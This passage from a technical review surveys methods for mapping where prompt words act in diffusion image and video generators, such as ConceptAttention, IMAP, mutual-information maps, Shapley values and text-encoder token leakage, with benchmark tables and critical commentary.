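The method prevents the concept from influencing the position, so a high score means only that the two have gathered similar content. Even when the prompt contains "dog", the map is made from a separate copy of the word, which attends to different tokens than the copy in the prompt does.

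### Scores on photographs

Helbling and colleagues tested the method with FLUX.1 [schnell] on photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 photographs, each mainly of one central object. They also used 930 photographs from Pascal VOC with a single class of object and, in a separate test, 1,449 that could contain several classes. They encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise and passed it through the denoiser. For the single-object tests, the concept list held the correct class and fixed background words such as "grass" and "sky", and the mask kept the positions that scored above the map's mean.

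The table gives mean IoU and mean average precision (mAP), both multiplied by 100. Average precision measures how well a map ranks the object's positions above the rest, and it doesn't require a threshold.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation, mAP | Pascal VOC single class, mIoU | Pascal VOC single class, mAP | Pascal VOC several classes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
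| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 90.2 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention, FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 | 11.0 |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 | 88.9 | not tested |

ConceptAttention leads in every column, but its lead is much smaller in average precision. On the single-class Pascal VOC photographs, raw attention trails it by 22 points in mIoU but only one point in mAP. Raw attention ranks the positions almost as well, so much of its mIoU deficit comes from thresholding the map at its mean.

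DINO, a vision network that received no class name, scored 69.4 on ImageNet-Segmentation. A map can evidently score well on these photographs by finding the main object, regardless of the word. The test with several classes is better evidence that a map depends on the word, because each position takes the label of its highest-scoring concept. ConceptAttention has a large lead on that test, where the closest competitor, a CLIP method called TextSpan, scored 38.1.

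Helbling and colleagues also changed parts of the method and measured mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.0 |
| No softmax over the concepts | 65.0 |
| Compare queries and keys instead of outputs | 59.9 |
| Compare value vectors instead of outputs | 29.7 |
| Concepts attend only to the image | 62.0 |
| Concepts attend only to one another | 34.9 |
| Concepts attend to nothing | 35.7 |

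The concept vectors' attention to the image matters most. Without it, the vectors contain nothing about the particular picture, and the score falls by half. Attention between concepts adds another nine points. Helbling and colleagues suggest it may do so by pushing similar concepts apart.

Deeper blocks gave better maps than shallow ones, and combining blocks worked better than using any single block. The main results use the last ten double-stream blocks. The best noise level was in the middle to late part of the schedule, not at zero, and Helbling and colleagues used 500 on a scale of 1,000.

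### Photographs and generated pictures

The pictures in these tests already contained the object. A half-noised photograph of a dog still shows much of the dog's outline, so the denoiser only has to recognise it. When it generates a picture, the model also has to place the dog. A four-step run with evenly spaced noise levels reaches the level used in the tests only at the start of its third step. The score of 71.0 is therefore little evidence about maps from the first half of a run, when the layout forms.

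The tests also assume that the named object is present. People often want a map because a generated picture has gone wrong, for instance when a prompt for a giraffe and a zebra yields one animal with features of both, but photographs contain few such cases. Finding out whether early maps can predict a missing object would require separate tests on generated pictures.

Helbling and colleagues' online demonstration makes maps for generated pictures from any prompt and concept list, but it has no object outlines to score the maps against. For a direct test, annotators could outline objects in FLUX pictures, as they did for Tang and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion. Researchers could then score two maps against the outlines at each noise level, one from the original run and one from the finished picture with fresh noise added. If the maps from the original run scored much lower at high noise,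 results on photographs would overstate how well the method works during generation.

### The concept list changes the map

Because of the final softmax, each concept's score depends on which other concepts the user lists. In the earlier example, "dog" scored 0.73 against "sofa". If the user adds "puppy" and its output is also (0, 1), the score for "dog" falls to 0.42, although the picture is the same. Leaving out a concept raises the scores of the others. Suppose a position on a cat has dot products of 1 with "dog" and −1 with "sky". With only those two concepts, it scores 0.88 for "dog". Adding "cat", with a dot product of 3, lowers this to 0.12.

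Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, reduce this dependence by averaging over shorter versions of the list. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. For one concept's map, it averages the scores within each list length and then across lengths. In the example, "dog" scores 1.00 alone, 0.73 with "sofa", 0.50 with "puppy" and 0.42 with both, so

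(1.00 + (0.73 + 0.50)/2 + 0.42)/3 ≈ 0.68

Without "puppy" in the list, the same average is (1.00 + 0.73)/2, or about 0.87. Adding "puppy" now lowers the value for "dog" by 0.19 instead of 0.31. The calculation reuses stored vectors, so it still needs only one pass through the model.

Baniecki and colleagues tested this averaging on FLUX.1 [schnell] with long lists that included many classes absent from the photograph. On Pascal VOC, mean IoU rose from 64.5 to 76.8 for single objects and from 47.6 to 55.3 for several objects. On COCO, it rose from 65.6 to 72.0 and from 35.0 to 39.0, respectively. The single-object VOC score of 76.8 is close to the 76.5 that Helbling and colleagues got with a short list, so averaging seems to make a long list work about as well as a well-chosen short one. It is most useful to someone who doesn't know what the picture contains.

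### Cleaner masks

Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVISEG* that diffusion transformers contain better information about where objects are than these maps show. Their method refines the scores from ConceptAttention or *Seg4Diff* in three stages, without further training.

It first averages the scores over several noise levels. It then adds a visual comparison. For each concept, it collects the highest-scoring positions from a pool of unlabelled photographs and averages their internal features into a prototype, so that a position can match the typical appearance of a dog as well as the word. This helps when a map finds a horse but scores it as a cow. Finally, positions with similar features share their scores:

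F ← αPF + (1 − α)S

S holds the scores so far, F starts as a copy of S, and P links each position to its nearest neighbours in feature space. If two positions are linked only to each other and score 0.9 and 0.2 for "dog", repeating the update with α = 0.5 brings their scores to 0.67 and 0.43. The low score might belong to the middle of a dog's body, where maps often have a gap.

Across six benchmarks, MAVISEG raised mean IoU by an average of 4.0 points over ConceptAttention and 4.5 over *Seg4Diff*. It had the highest mean IoU among training-free methods on every benchmark. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as evidence that the masks lose information the model has. That seems right for the sharing step, which uses only features from the same picture. But the prototypes come from other photographs, so their contribution doesn't show what information the model had about the picture being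 segmented.

A user who sees only the refined map can't tell that one position rose from 0.2 to 0.43 because of its neighbour. For interpretation, the unrefined map is the better record of how each position matched the concept, even if its outline is worse.

### Motion words in video

In the published version of their paper, Helbling and colleagues also apply ConceptAttention to video. A word such as "walking" is harder to map than "dog", because the map should mark only the moving object, and only in the frames where it moves. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents IMAP, a method for mapping such motion words.

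IMAP first finds, in each frame, the image position s whose query best matches the concept's key. This position stands in for the word. In a check on real videos, it fell on the named object 95% of the time. The map then measures how similar the attention output of every position i is to the output at s:

map_i = o_i · o_s

Both vectors now come from the video, and the method doesn't apply a softmax over concepts. Jun and colleagues object to that softmax because it makes concepts compete, even though one position can represent several, such as "leg" and "walking". This part of the method, which they call GramCol, also works for objects.

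For motion words, IMAP keeps only the five attention heads in each layer whose outputs differ most between frames. It ranks the heads by the Calinski–Harabasz index,

CHI = (B/(F − 1)) / (W/(N − F))

where B is the variation between frame averages, W the variation within frames, F the number of frames and N the number of positions in the whole clip. A head that only kept track of the frame number would also rank high. But across 1,500 sampled maps the index had a correlation of 0.60 with map quality, and five random heads did much worse than the selected ones.

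To test the maps, Jun and colleagues added noise to 504 real fixed-camera clips covering 150 motion words. OpenAI's language model o3-pro graded each map from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including whether it marked the right place and the right frames. These are the results for CogVideoX-5B, an open video model with joint attention.

| Method | Right place | Right frames | Average of five criteria |
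|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ConceptAttention | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| IMAP, five selected heads | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| IMAP, five random heads | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

IMAP also scored highest on two other models, but the published ConceptAttention scores are the same for both models on all five criteria, which may be a copying error.

The grades agreed fairly well with those of five human observers, with a correlation of 0.75 for the average. Agreement was weakest, at 0.44, for the right frames, the criterion that most distinguishes a motion map from an object map. IMAP's results also depend heavily on the number of heads selected per layer. With three or ten, its average was 0.49, barely above ConceptAttention's, which is a good reason to test several settings when using IMAP on a new model.

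The gain is smaller for ordinary objects. On 343 videos with outlined objects, GramCol reached a mean IoU of 28.9, compared with 25.0 for ConceptAttention and 16.8 for raw attention. A specialised segmentation method built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 60.6.

The failures are more informative about what the maps mean. When a model did not generate the requested motion, IMAP still highlighted the object likely to perform it. When the person throwing a ball was outside the frame, IMAP sometimes highlighted the fox catching the ball. The maps show what the model associates with the word, so a bright area does not prove that the model generated the motion.

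IMAP also works on Wan2.1, a video model with separate cross-attention, but only for verbs in the prompt. It averaged 0.51 on the large version, compared with 0.43 for raw attention, but both averaged 0.43 on the small version. It does not work on SANA-Video, whose text encoder is a language model that effectively rewrites the prompt, so researchers can't tell which token vector belongs to which word. Qwen-Image-2.1 also encodes text with a language model, so it's worth checking that its tokens still correspond to the prompt words before mapping them.

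### Which map to use

The choice of mapping method depends on how text enters the denoiser and whether the word is in the prompt. For U-Nets, the attention heads selected by Park and colleagues are an alternative to DAAM when a word has two meanings.

| Model | What the user wants to locate | Map | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | A word in the prompt | DAAM | Use one colour scale for all words |
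| U-Net | One sense of an ambiguous word | DAAM with selected heads | The number of heads affects the result |
| U-Net | Something not in the prompt | OVAM | The word had no effect on the picture |
| Joint-attention transformer | A word in the prompt | Image-to-text weights, as in *Seg4Diff* | Find the useful blocks for each model |
| Joint-attention transformer | Any concept | ConceptAttention | Include the background and avoid near-synonyms |
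| Joint-attention transformer | Concepts from a long list | ConceptAttention with Shapley averaging | Tests so far use photographs |
| Joint-attention transformer | An accurate outline | MAVISEG | Scores spread between positions |
| Video transformer | A motion | IMAP | It may mark an object that does not move |

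## Measuring a word's influence without attention weights

In newer diffusion transformers, image positions may hardly attend to the prompt's words. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that most of their attention to text goes to template tokens, the fixed wording that the system wraps around every prompt. Padding tokens also distort the attention weights, so *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) rejects summed cross-attention as a way to rank tokens. A researcher can avoid both problems by removing a word and measuring what changes.

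### Removing the word and comparing the pictures

The simplest test is to delete the word, regenerate the image with the same seed, and subtract one image from the other. This gives a fair idea of how much different kinds of words matter. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) compared over 15,000 Stable Diffusion images from more than 2,000 prompt variations. Simple adjectives had a relatively small effect, nouns had a large one, and artists' names had the largest.

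The difference between the two pictures is a poor map of the word's influence, though, because changing one word can alter the whole picture even with the same seed, as Hertz and colleagues showed with their cake edits.

The changes spread because each denoising step starts from the result of the last. Suppose a two-pixel image is generated in two steps. In the first step, the word "dog" raises the left pixel by 1. In the second, the word has no direct effect, but the denoiser adds half of the left pixel's value to the right pixel, as it might when drawing a shadow to match the dog. Deleting "dog" then lowers the left pixel by 1 and the right pixel by 0.5, although the word never affected the right pixel directly.

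The total effect of a word is the change in the finished picture when the word is missing from the whole run. Its direct effect at a step is the change in the denoiser's prediction when the word is missing from that step only and the noisy image stays the same:

total effect = x₀(prompt) − x₀(prompt without the word)

direct effect at t = ε̂(x_t | prompt) − ε̂(x_t | prompt without the word)

In the example, the direct effect on the two pixels is (1, 0) in the first step and (0, 0) in the second, while the total effect is (1, 0.5). In a real run with dozens of steps, a small early difference can lead to a different layout, and deleting the same word with a different seed may change other parts of the picture. The size of the total effect can therefore be measured, but the effect can't be tied to a fixed part of the image. A direct effect can be located because both predictions refer to the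 same noisy image, but it leaves out the changes that follow from it in later steps.

*MagicFusion* (2023) maps the direct effect of a whole prompt by taking the absolute difference between the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt, then blurring it to remove fine noise. A run with guidance already computes this difference. To map a single word, a researcher would replace the empty prompt with the full prompt minus that word.

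### Information at each pixel

A direct effect applies to one noise level and one draw of noise. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, combine many of them into an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much a word reduces uncertainty about the picture. The method has four steps:

1. Add noise to a finished picture at a randomly chosen level.
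2. Run the denoiser on this noised picture twice, with and without the word.
3. Square the difference between the two predictions at each pixel (in practice, each position of the latent).
4. Repeat this at other noise levels and integrate the results over the noise level.

The integral runs over the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, a = log(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)), which is 0 when signal and noise are equally strong. For pixel j, the mutual information (MI) compares the word alone with an empty prompt:

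MI_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_a | word) − ε̂(x_a | empty))_j²] da

The conditional mutual information (CMI) compares the full prompt with the rest of the prompt:

CMI_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_a | word, rest) − ε̂(x_a | rest))_j²] da

E is the average over draws of noise. Kong and colleagues sample *a* between −5 and 7, which corresponds to ᾱ between about 0.007 and 0.999, because noise levels outside this range contribute almost nothing.

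The link with information comes from the denoising error. For an ideal denoiser, half the squared error, integrated over a, equals −log p(x₀) plus a constant. A word that makes a picture more probable therefore makes its noise easier to predict:

log p(x₀ | word) − log p(x₀) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(x_a)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_a | word)‖²] da

The MI formula replaces this drop in error with the squared distance between the two predictions. The drop and the squared distance are equal on average over pictures and prompts, because the remaining error of an ideal prediction is uncorrelated with anything computed from the noised picture and the prompt. Kong and colleagues prefer the squared distance because it varies less between samples and is never negative. Because it is never negative, it is also safe to minimise, and *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the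 Mutual Information* (2026) minimises it to make a model forget a concept.

For a single picture, the two versions can have opposite signs. If the word "dog" makes a picture of a cat less probable, the drop in error is negative, but the squared distance is still positive. A bright pixel in an MI or CMI map means that the word changes the prediction there, even if the word doesn't describe the picture.

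This invented example uses one pixel on an aircraft and one in the sky. The table gives the predicted noise at each pixel under four prompts at two noise levels.

| Prompt | Aircraft, a = −1 | Sky, a = −1 | Aircraft, a = 1 | Sky, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| airplane | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| turboprop | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| turboprop airplane | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

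If each level stands for a band of width 2, the factor ½ cancels and the integral becomes a sum of squares. The MI of "airplane" is then 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.20 at the aircraft pixel and 0.20² + 0² = 0.04 at the sky pixel. Its CMI given "turboprop" is only 0.10² + 0² = 0.01 at the aircraft pixel and 0 at the sky pixel, so "airplane" is informative alone but adds little once the prompt contains "turboprop".

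### Nouns, abstract words and relations

Kong and colleagues tested these measures on COCO photographs, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 without guidance. For nouns, they compared CMI masks with hand-drawn outlines on 6,927 image-caption pairs in which the caption named the object, covering 79 object classes. The table gives mean IoU times 100 for different numbers of denoising steps or sampled noise levels.

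| Map | 1 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of the whole picture | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Attention (DAAM) | 37.9 | 34.5 | 35.4 |
| CMI | 21.7 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| "Attention+Information" | 38.0 | 42.5 | 42.8 |

CMI locates objects slightly less accurately than attention does. Its maps concentrate on details such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, which lowers its IoU because the reference outline covers the whole animal. This doesn't make CMI a worse measure of influence, since the word may well matter most at those details. All the scores are somewhat inflated because each method used the threshold that worked best on the test images.

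The combined method in the last row appears to record ordinary attention maps on independently noised copies of the photograph, instead of along a normal denoising run. If so, its lead of about eight points is evidence about which noisy images to use for attention maps, not about the value of CMI or of combining the two measures.

Maps for abstract words can't be checked against an object's outline, so Kong and colleagues looked at ten cases each of verbs, numbers, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. They judged the MI maps intuitively plausible, especially for adjectives and adverbs, where the maps picked out relevant details better than attention did. They had no independent raters, so this is weaker evidence than the human ratings that Tang and colleagues collected for DAAM.

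MI and CMI, summed over the whole picture, had a correlation of 0.89 for nouns but only 0.17 for abstract words. CMI for the abstract words was mostly close to zero, so an adverb's MI map may look convincing even though the rest of the caption already supplied nearly all of the adverb's information about the image.

A further experiment used the information in a whole caption to choose between the correct caption and altered ones. On a test of relations between objects, where guessing would score 50%, the method scored 69.1%, compared with 51.4% for OpenCLIP, an image-text matching model with the same text encoder. The method did well on "wearing" (84.1%) and "sitting on" (78.9%), but scored only 51.2% on "to the left of" and 49.3% on "to the right of". Stable Diffusion 2.1 seems to extract almost no usable information from the order of the objects in such captions, so a map for "left" in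 this model deserves little trust, even if it looks plausible.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

To test faithfulness, Kong and colleagues omitted a word from the caption and checked whether each measure had predicted the change in the picture. They took 100 photographs, ten from each of ten classes, and ran a deterministic sampler backwards to turn each one into noise. Running it forwards with the full caption recovered the photograph almost perfectly in nearly all cases. They then ran it forwards without one word and measured the distance between the old and new pictures.

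| Correlation with the change | CMI | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Pixel by pixel | 0.27 | 0.21 |

CMI did better on both counts, but neither measure predicts the change well. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much the pictures changed. The published margins for the whole-picture figures, about ±0.01, seem too small for a sample of 100 pictures, where a correlation of this size would normally have a standard error of about 0.09. CMI's lead of 0.10 is therefore suggestive at best.

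The pixel-level average combines very different cases. In one example where the change stayed local, the correlation was 0.73 for CMI and 0.77 for attention. In another, changing one word altered the whole picture, and the correlations were 0.25 for CMI and −0.21 for attention. Kong and colleagues explain that a small change in the first step can grow into a global one. Since CMI adds up direct effects, it cannot show where those effects will spread in later steps.

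CMI is better at identifying words that do nothing. If a word has no direct effect anywhere along a deterministic run, the run follows the same path without it. CMI is measured on freshly noised copies of the picture instead of the path itself, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the path would stay the same. Still, Kong and colleagues generally found that omitting words with low CMI left the picture unchanged. Omitting a word with high CMI will probably change something, though not necessarily where the map is bright.

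### When other words make a word redundant

In many of the cases where attention misleads, the rest of the prompt already implies the word, but attention to it can be strong anyway. In a photograph of a woman in a hospital, omitting "bed" from the caption had no visible effect, because the model places a woman in a hospital on a bed by default. The CMI of "bed" was therefore low.

Mutual information (MI) is useful for finding what the model associates with "bed", and conditional mutual information (CMI) for predicting the effect of deleting the word. But if two synonyms make each other redundant, both can have a CMI near zero even though deleting both would change the picture substantially.

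Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, try to separate these cases by splitting the information from two words into four parts:

MI(both) = redundant + unique to word 1 + unique to word 2 + synergistic

The redundant part is information that both words supply, and the synergistic part is information that only their combination supplies, as when "baseball" and "bat" together rule out the animal. Suppose "bed" and "mattress" each have a mutual information of 0.20, the pair has 0.22, and the redundant part is 0.18. Each word then has a unique part of 0.02, and the synergistic part is zero.

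Everything depends on how one calculates the redundant part. Let i₁ and i₂ be the MI of the two words and h₁ and h₂ their surprisals, −log p(word), which Zawar and colleagues estimate with a language model called BERT. Their formula is

redundant = min(h₁, h₂) − min(h₁ − i₁, h₂ − i₂)

This formula can give strange results at a single pixel. Suppose two words have surprisals of 6 and 9 bits, and at some pixel the first has an MI of 0.10 bits and the second has none. The redundancy is then 6 − min(5.90, 9) = 0.10 bits, so the formula counts all of the first word's information as shared, even though the second word supplied none. MI values per pixel are small (Kong and colleagues end their colour scale at 0.15 bits), while the surprisals of two words can easily differ by several bits. When they do, the redundancy map is the same as the MI map of the more common word.

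Zawar and colleagues report that their redundancy maps highlight the right region for synonyms and for pairs that Stable Diffusion 2.1 fused into one animal, such as "cat" and "elephant", whereas overlaps of MI, CMI or DAAM maps were very sparse. Part of this difference comes from how they computed these overlaps. They kept only positions that were more than 1.5 standard deviations above the map's mean for both words. If a map's values followed a normal distribution, only about 7% of its positions would pass that threshold.

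They also deleted words from prompts to see how the picture changed. In a picture with a laptop and a mouse, removing "laptop" changed a lot, but removing "mouse" changed little. The MI, CMI and DAAM maps for "mouse" were nonetheless all bright, so CMI failed here at the task it had seemed best at. However, the results are selected examples with no success rate. The edit also starts by adding noise to the existing picture, which can preserve the mouse whatever the new prompt contains.

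### Shapley values

Deleting one word at a time also misjudges words that work together. The Shapley value, which Baniecki and colleagues used to average over concept lists, offers a compromise. For n words, let v(S) be some score of the picture generated from only the words in S. The value of word i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two words and a score of 1 when an object appears, there are two revealing cases.

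| Case | Score lost by deleting one word | Score from that word alone | Shapley value of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unlike the deletion scores, the Shapley values add up to the full effect in both cases. But the Shapley values are identical for redundant and synergistic words, so the other two columns are worth reporting as well.

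Calculating exact Shapley values requires a picture for every subset of words, or 1,024 pictures for a ten-word prompt. *VerifyPrompt* (2024) defines a Shapley value for prompt tokens using the CLIP score between the picture and the prompt, but estimates it by removing one token, which gives the deletion score instead. *PixelSHAP* (2025) starts with the same shortcut when it hides objects from vision-language models, citing a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. That figure does not apply to image generators, and the shortcut fails completely in the first row of the table.

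Other methods score words without using the Shapley value. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) score each word's influence on social bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures, using a language model that predicts missing words. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) varies the words of an instruction to image-editing models such as Instruct-Pix2Pix and fits a regression that gives each word a weight. These methods colour the words of the prompt by influence, rather than regions of the picture, so they measure how much each word matters without locating its effect.

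### Gradients and masks

Gradients can score all the words together. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, move the input in small steps from a neutral baseline v′ to its actual value v and add up the slope of some output F along the way:

IG_i = (v_i − v′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂v_i (v′ + s(v − v′)) ds

The scores add up to F(v) − F(v′). If F = v₁ · v₂ and both entries rise from 0 to 1, each gets a score of ∫ s ds = 0.5, which matches the Shapley value when both words are necessary. For an image generator, F could be the average prediction in one region. This needs one backward pass per region at each point of the path, far fewer than the one pass per pixel that led Tang and colleagues to avoid gradients.

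*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. At a given step, the method holds the text generated so far fixed and uses a masked prompt as the baseline, so the scores divide up the prompt's direct effect at that step. The same design could be applied to image generators by holding the noisy latent fixed, but the evidence for the method comes from text.

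Masking parts of the noisy latent shows which regions the denoiser's prediction depends on, but doesn't link those regions to words in the prompt. In *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, Park, Ju and Lee (2024) introduce DF-RISE, which masks random parts of the latent, runs the denoiser and compares the result with the output from the unmasked latent. It then makes a map by adding up the masks, each weighted by how similar the output stayed. In their examples, the regions that matter spread from the main objects to finer details. A companion method, DF-CAM, uses gradients and activations inside the U-Net to look for concepts from the prompt.

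The compute these methods need varies by a factor of a hundred or more. The table counts denoiser evaluations for a ten-word prompt and a 50-step run, where guidance doubles the number of evaluations for each finished picture. The numbers of noise samples, path points and masks are only examples.

| Method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of every word at every step, on saved latents | 500 |
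| Deleting each word and generating again | 1,100 |
| CMI of every word, 100 noise samples | 1,100 |
| Integrated gradients for one region, 20 points per step | 1,000, plus 1,000 backward passes |
| DF-RISE, 100 masks per step | 5,050 |
| Exact Shapley values | 102,400 |

CMI runs faster than you would expect from its total compute, because the noised copies are independent and the denoiser can process them in parallel. On closed generators, users can compute deletion and Shapley scores only if the service lets them fix the seed.

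Tests of gradient and Shapley-style scores for prompt words are scarce. The master's thesis *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (Yadeta, 2025) combines integrated gradients, a continuous form of the Shapley value and cross-attention maps for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The usual test adds or removes inputs in order of their scores and tracks how quickly the output recovers or degrades. The combined method improved on DF-RISE and DF-CAM by 12.4% for adding and 9.1% for removing. But DF-RISE doesn't score words, and the combined method takes its regions partly from attention, so this is weak evidence for attribution without attention weights. *TokenShapley* (2025), a method for language models, leaves text-to-image generation to future work because it needs exact matches between tokens, which are hard to define in pictures. No published test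 appears to compare CMI, integrated gradients and Shapley values on the same generated pictures and check each against how the picture changes when a word is deleted.

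## What each prompt token carries

An attention map shows where in the image the denoiser attends to a token's vector, which the text encoder has already mixed with the vectors of other tokens. Even an accurate map of the vector can therefore misrepresent the word's own effect on the image.

### How text encoders mix tokens

In CLIP, information flows in one direction, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, write this as a mask M inside the encoder's attention formula:

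softmax((QKᵀ + M)/√d) V, where M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ if j > i

CLIP masks later tokens by setting their attention scores to −∞, which become weights of zero, so each token takes information only from itself and earlier tokens. T5 has no such mask, so every token can take information from every other. Gemma, the language model that encodes prompts for the image generator Sana, masks later tokens as CLIP does.

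Suppose all tokens in "cat and dog" match each other equally well. One attention layer then gives "cat", "and" and "dog" these weights:

| Token the layer is updating | CLIP | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| and | ½, ½, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| dog | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

In CLIP, a word's vector can contain information about earlier words in the prompt but not later ones. If "cat" comes before "dog", the vector for "dog" contains some information about "cat", but not the reverse. Likewise, the vector for "rusty" in "a rusty shovel" contains nothing about the shovel. This may be one reason why the adjective maps of Tang and colleagues spread so far beyond the noun.

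### Which token of a word to plot

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested what individual vectors contain by generating pictures from them. They encoded the full prompt to get vectors h, and separately encoded a sequence of nothing but padding to get vectors p. For a chosen set of tokens S, they then gave the denoiser

t̃_i = h_i if i is in S, and p_i otherwise

A vision-language model judged whether the resulting picture showed the item. An item is a word or fixed expression that names one thing, such as "pelican" or "hot air balloon". The test covered 3,891 items from 1,053 prompts, with five seeds per prompt. The vision-language model agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on 50 sampled cases.

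In FLUX.1 [schnell], at least one of an item's tokens was enough on its own to produce the item in 89% of cases. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough. Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the item on their own.

Averaging the three maps for "pelican" would give two thirds of the weight to tokens that don't produce a pelican, so it is better to plot the map for "lic" separately. With CLIP or Gemma, the token to plot is usually the last one in the word, because it attends to the others. With T5 it can be any of them, and the spelling doesn't reliably show which. For "T-shirt", it can be "T". Kaplan and colleagues trained a single linear layer to identify redundant tokens from their vectors with 83% accuracy, which avoids generating an image for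 every token.

A token that fails alone might still help the others, so they also removed all the redundant tokens together from each of 339 prompts. Failures fell from 16.5% to 13%, with 14 pictures becoming correct and 2 becoming wrong. Random variation would have spoiled about as many pictures as it repaired, so the gain is probably real, though it rests on few pictures.

When no single token produced the item, all its tokens together also failed in 88% of cases. Kaplan and colleagues used T5 to generate descriptions of such items from their vectors, and 67% of the descriptions were correct. "Tuba" was described as a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. The encoder had represented the meaning but the denoiser could not draw it, so plotting a different token would not help.

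### When one word leaks into another

A user who writes "a pool by a table" presumably wants a swimming pool, but FLUX.1 [schnell] draws a pool table. The vector for "pool" from this prompt also produces a pool table when used alone. If the prompt says "chair" instead of "table", the vector for "pool" produces a swimming pool. A map for "pool" that covers the pool table is therefore accurate for the vector, even though the vector no longer encodes the user's likely meaning.

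To measure how often this happens, Kaplan and colleagues generated pictures from each item twice, once with its vectors from the full prompt and once with the item encoded alone. They counted a flow of information if a second item appeared only in the first picture, which happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (about 11%). Information flowed forwards and backwards through the prompt about equally often, as we would expect with T5. In Sana, the rate was 17% and information flowed only forwards.

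Some of this flow is harmless, as when "man" in "an old man" produces someone old. Excluding pairs of words that belong together like this, the rate was 6.5%. Both rates are rough because the judge was less reliable here, agreeing with annotators on 81% of 50 sampled cases. Still, they suggest that most T5 vectors mainly carry the meaning of their own word. For example, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" produced nothing green.

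Leakage matters most for words with two meanings. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts whose intended meaning was clear but which the model got wrong, such as a zebra near a bus station that came out as a zebra crossing. In 93% of them, the ambiguous word's vector already produced the wrong meaning. Replacing it with a vector from the short phrase "standing zebra" cut the share of wrong readings from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 [schnell] and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1 [dev]. This is strong evidence that the encoder caused most of these errors, but the prompts were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how common such errors are.

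The same procedure works as a check before plotting a map:

1. Generate a few pictures from the word's vectors in the full prompt, with padding vectors everywhere else.
2. Encode the word alone, or with its own adjective, and generate again with the same seeds.
3. If a different object or meaning appears only in the first set, put the clean vectors into the full prompt and see whether the picture changes.

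In FLUX.1, steps 1 and 2 also need a blank CLIP summary. Otherwise "table" could reach the picture without passing through "pool".

On a closed model, a user can instead change the word suspected of causing the leak. For the prompt about bats flying above a baseball stadium, Kaplan and colleagues replaced "baseball" with "football" and checked whether the animals appeared. By this test, Google's Nano Banana leaked in 26% of the 110 prompts, and in 42% of those where the ambiguous word came after its cue.

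### "A cat and a dog" in CLIP

Chen and colleagues studied leakage in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 400 prompts that each named two of 17 animals. The picture showed only the first animal in 46% of cases and only the second in 20%. Swapping the two names reversed the preference, so word order caused it. They propose that when "cat" comes before "dog", the token for "dog" picks up some of the meaning of "cat" and then steers the picture toward both animals.

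They tested this by blocking the image's attention to some of the tokens. They sorted the pictures with an object detector that agreed with human labels 81% of the time. The table gives percentages and uses "a cat and a dog" to stand for all the prompts.

| Blocked tokens | Both animals | Only the first | Only the second | Some mixture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25 | 46.00 | 20.00 | 20.25 | 1.50 |
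| "a cat and" | 2.75 | 3.00 | 82.00 | 9.00 | 3.25 |
| "and a dog" | 0.50 | 89.00 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| All five words | 3.00 | 33.25 | 42.00 | 17.75 | 4.00 |

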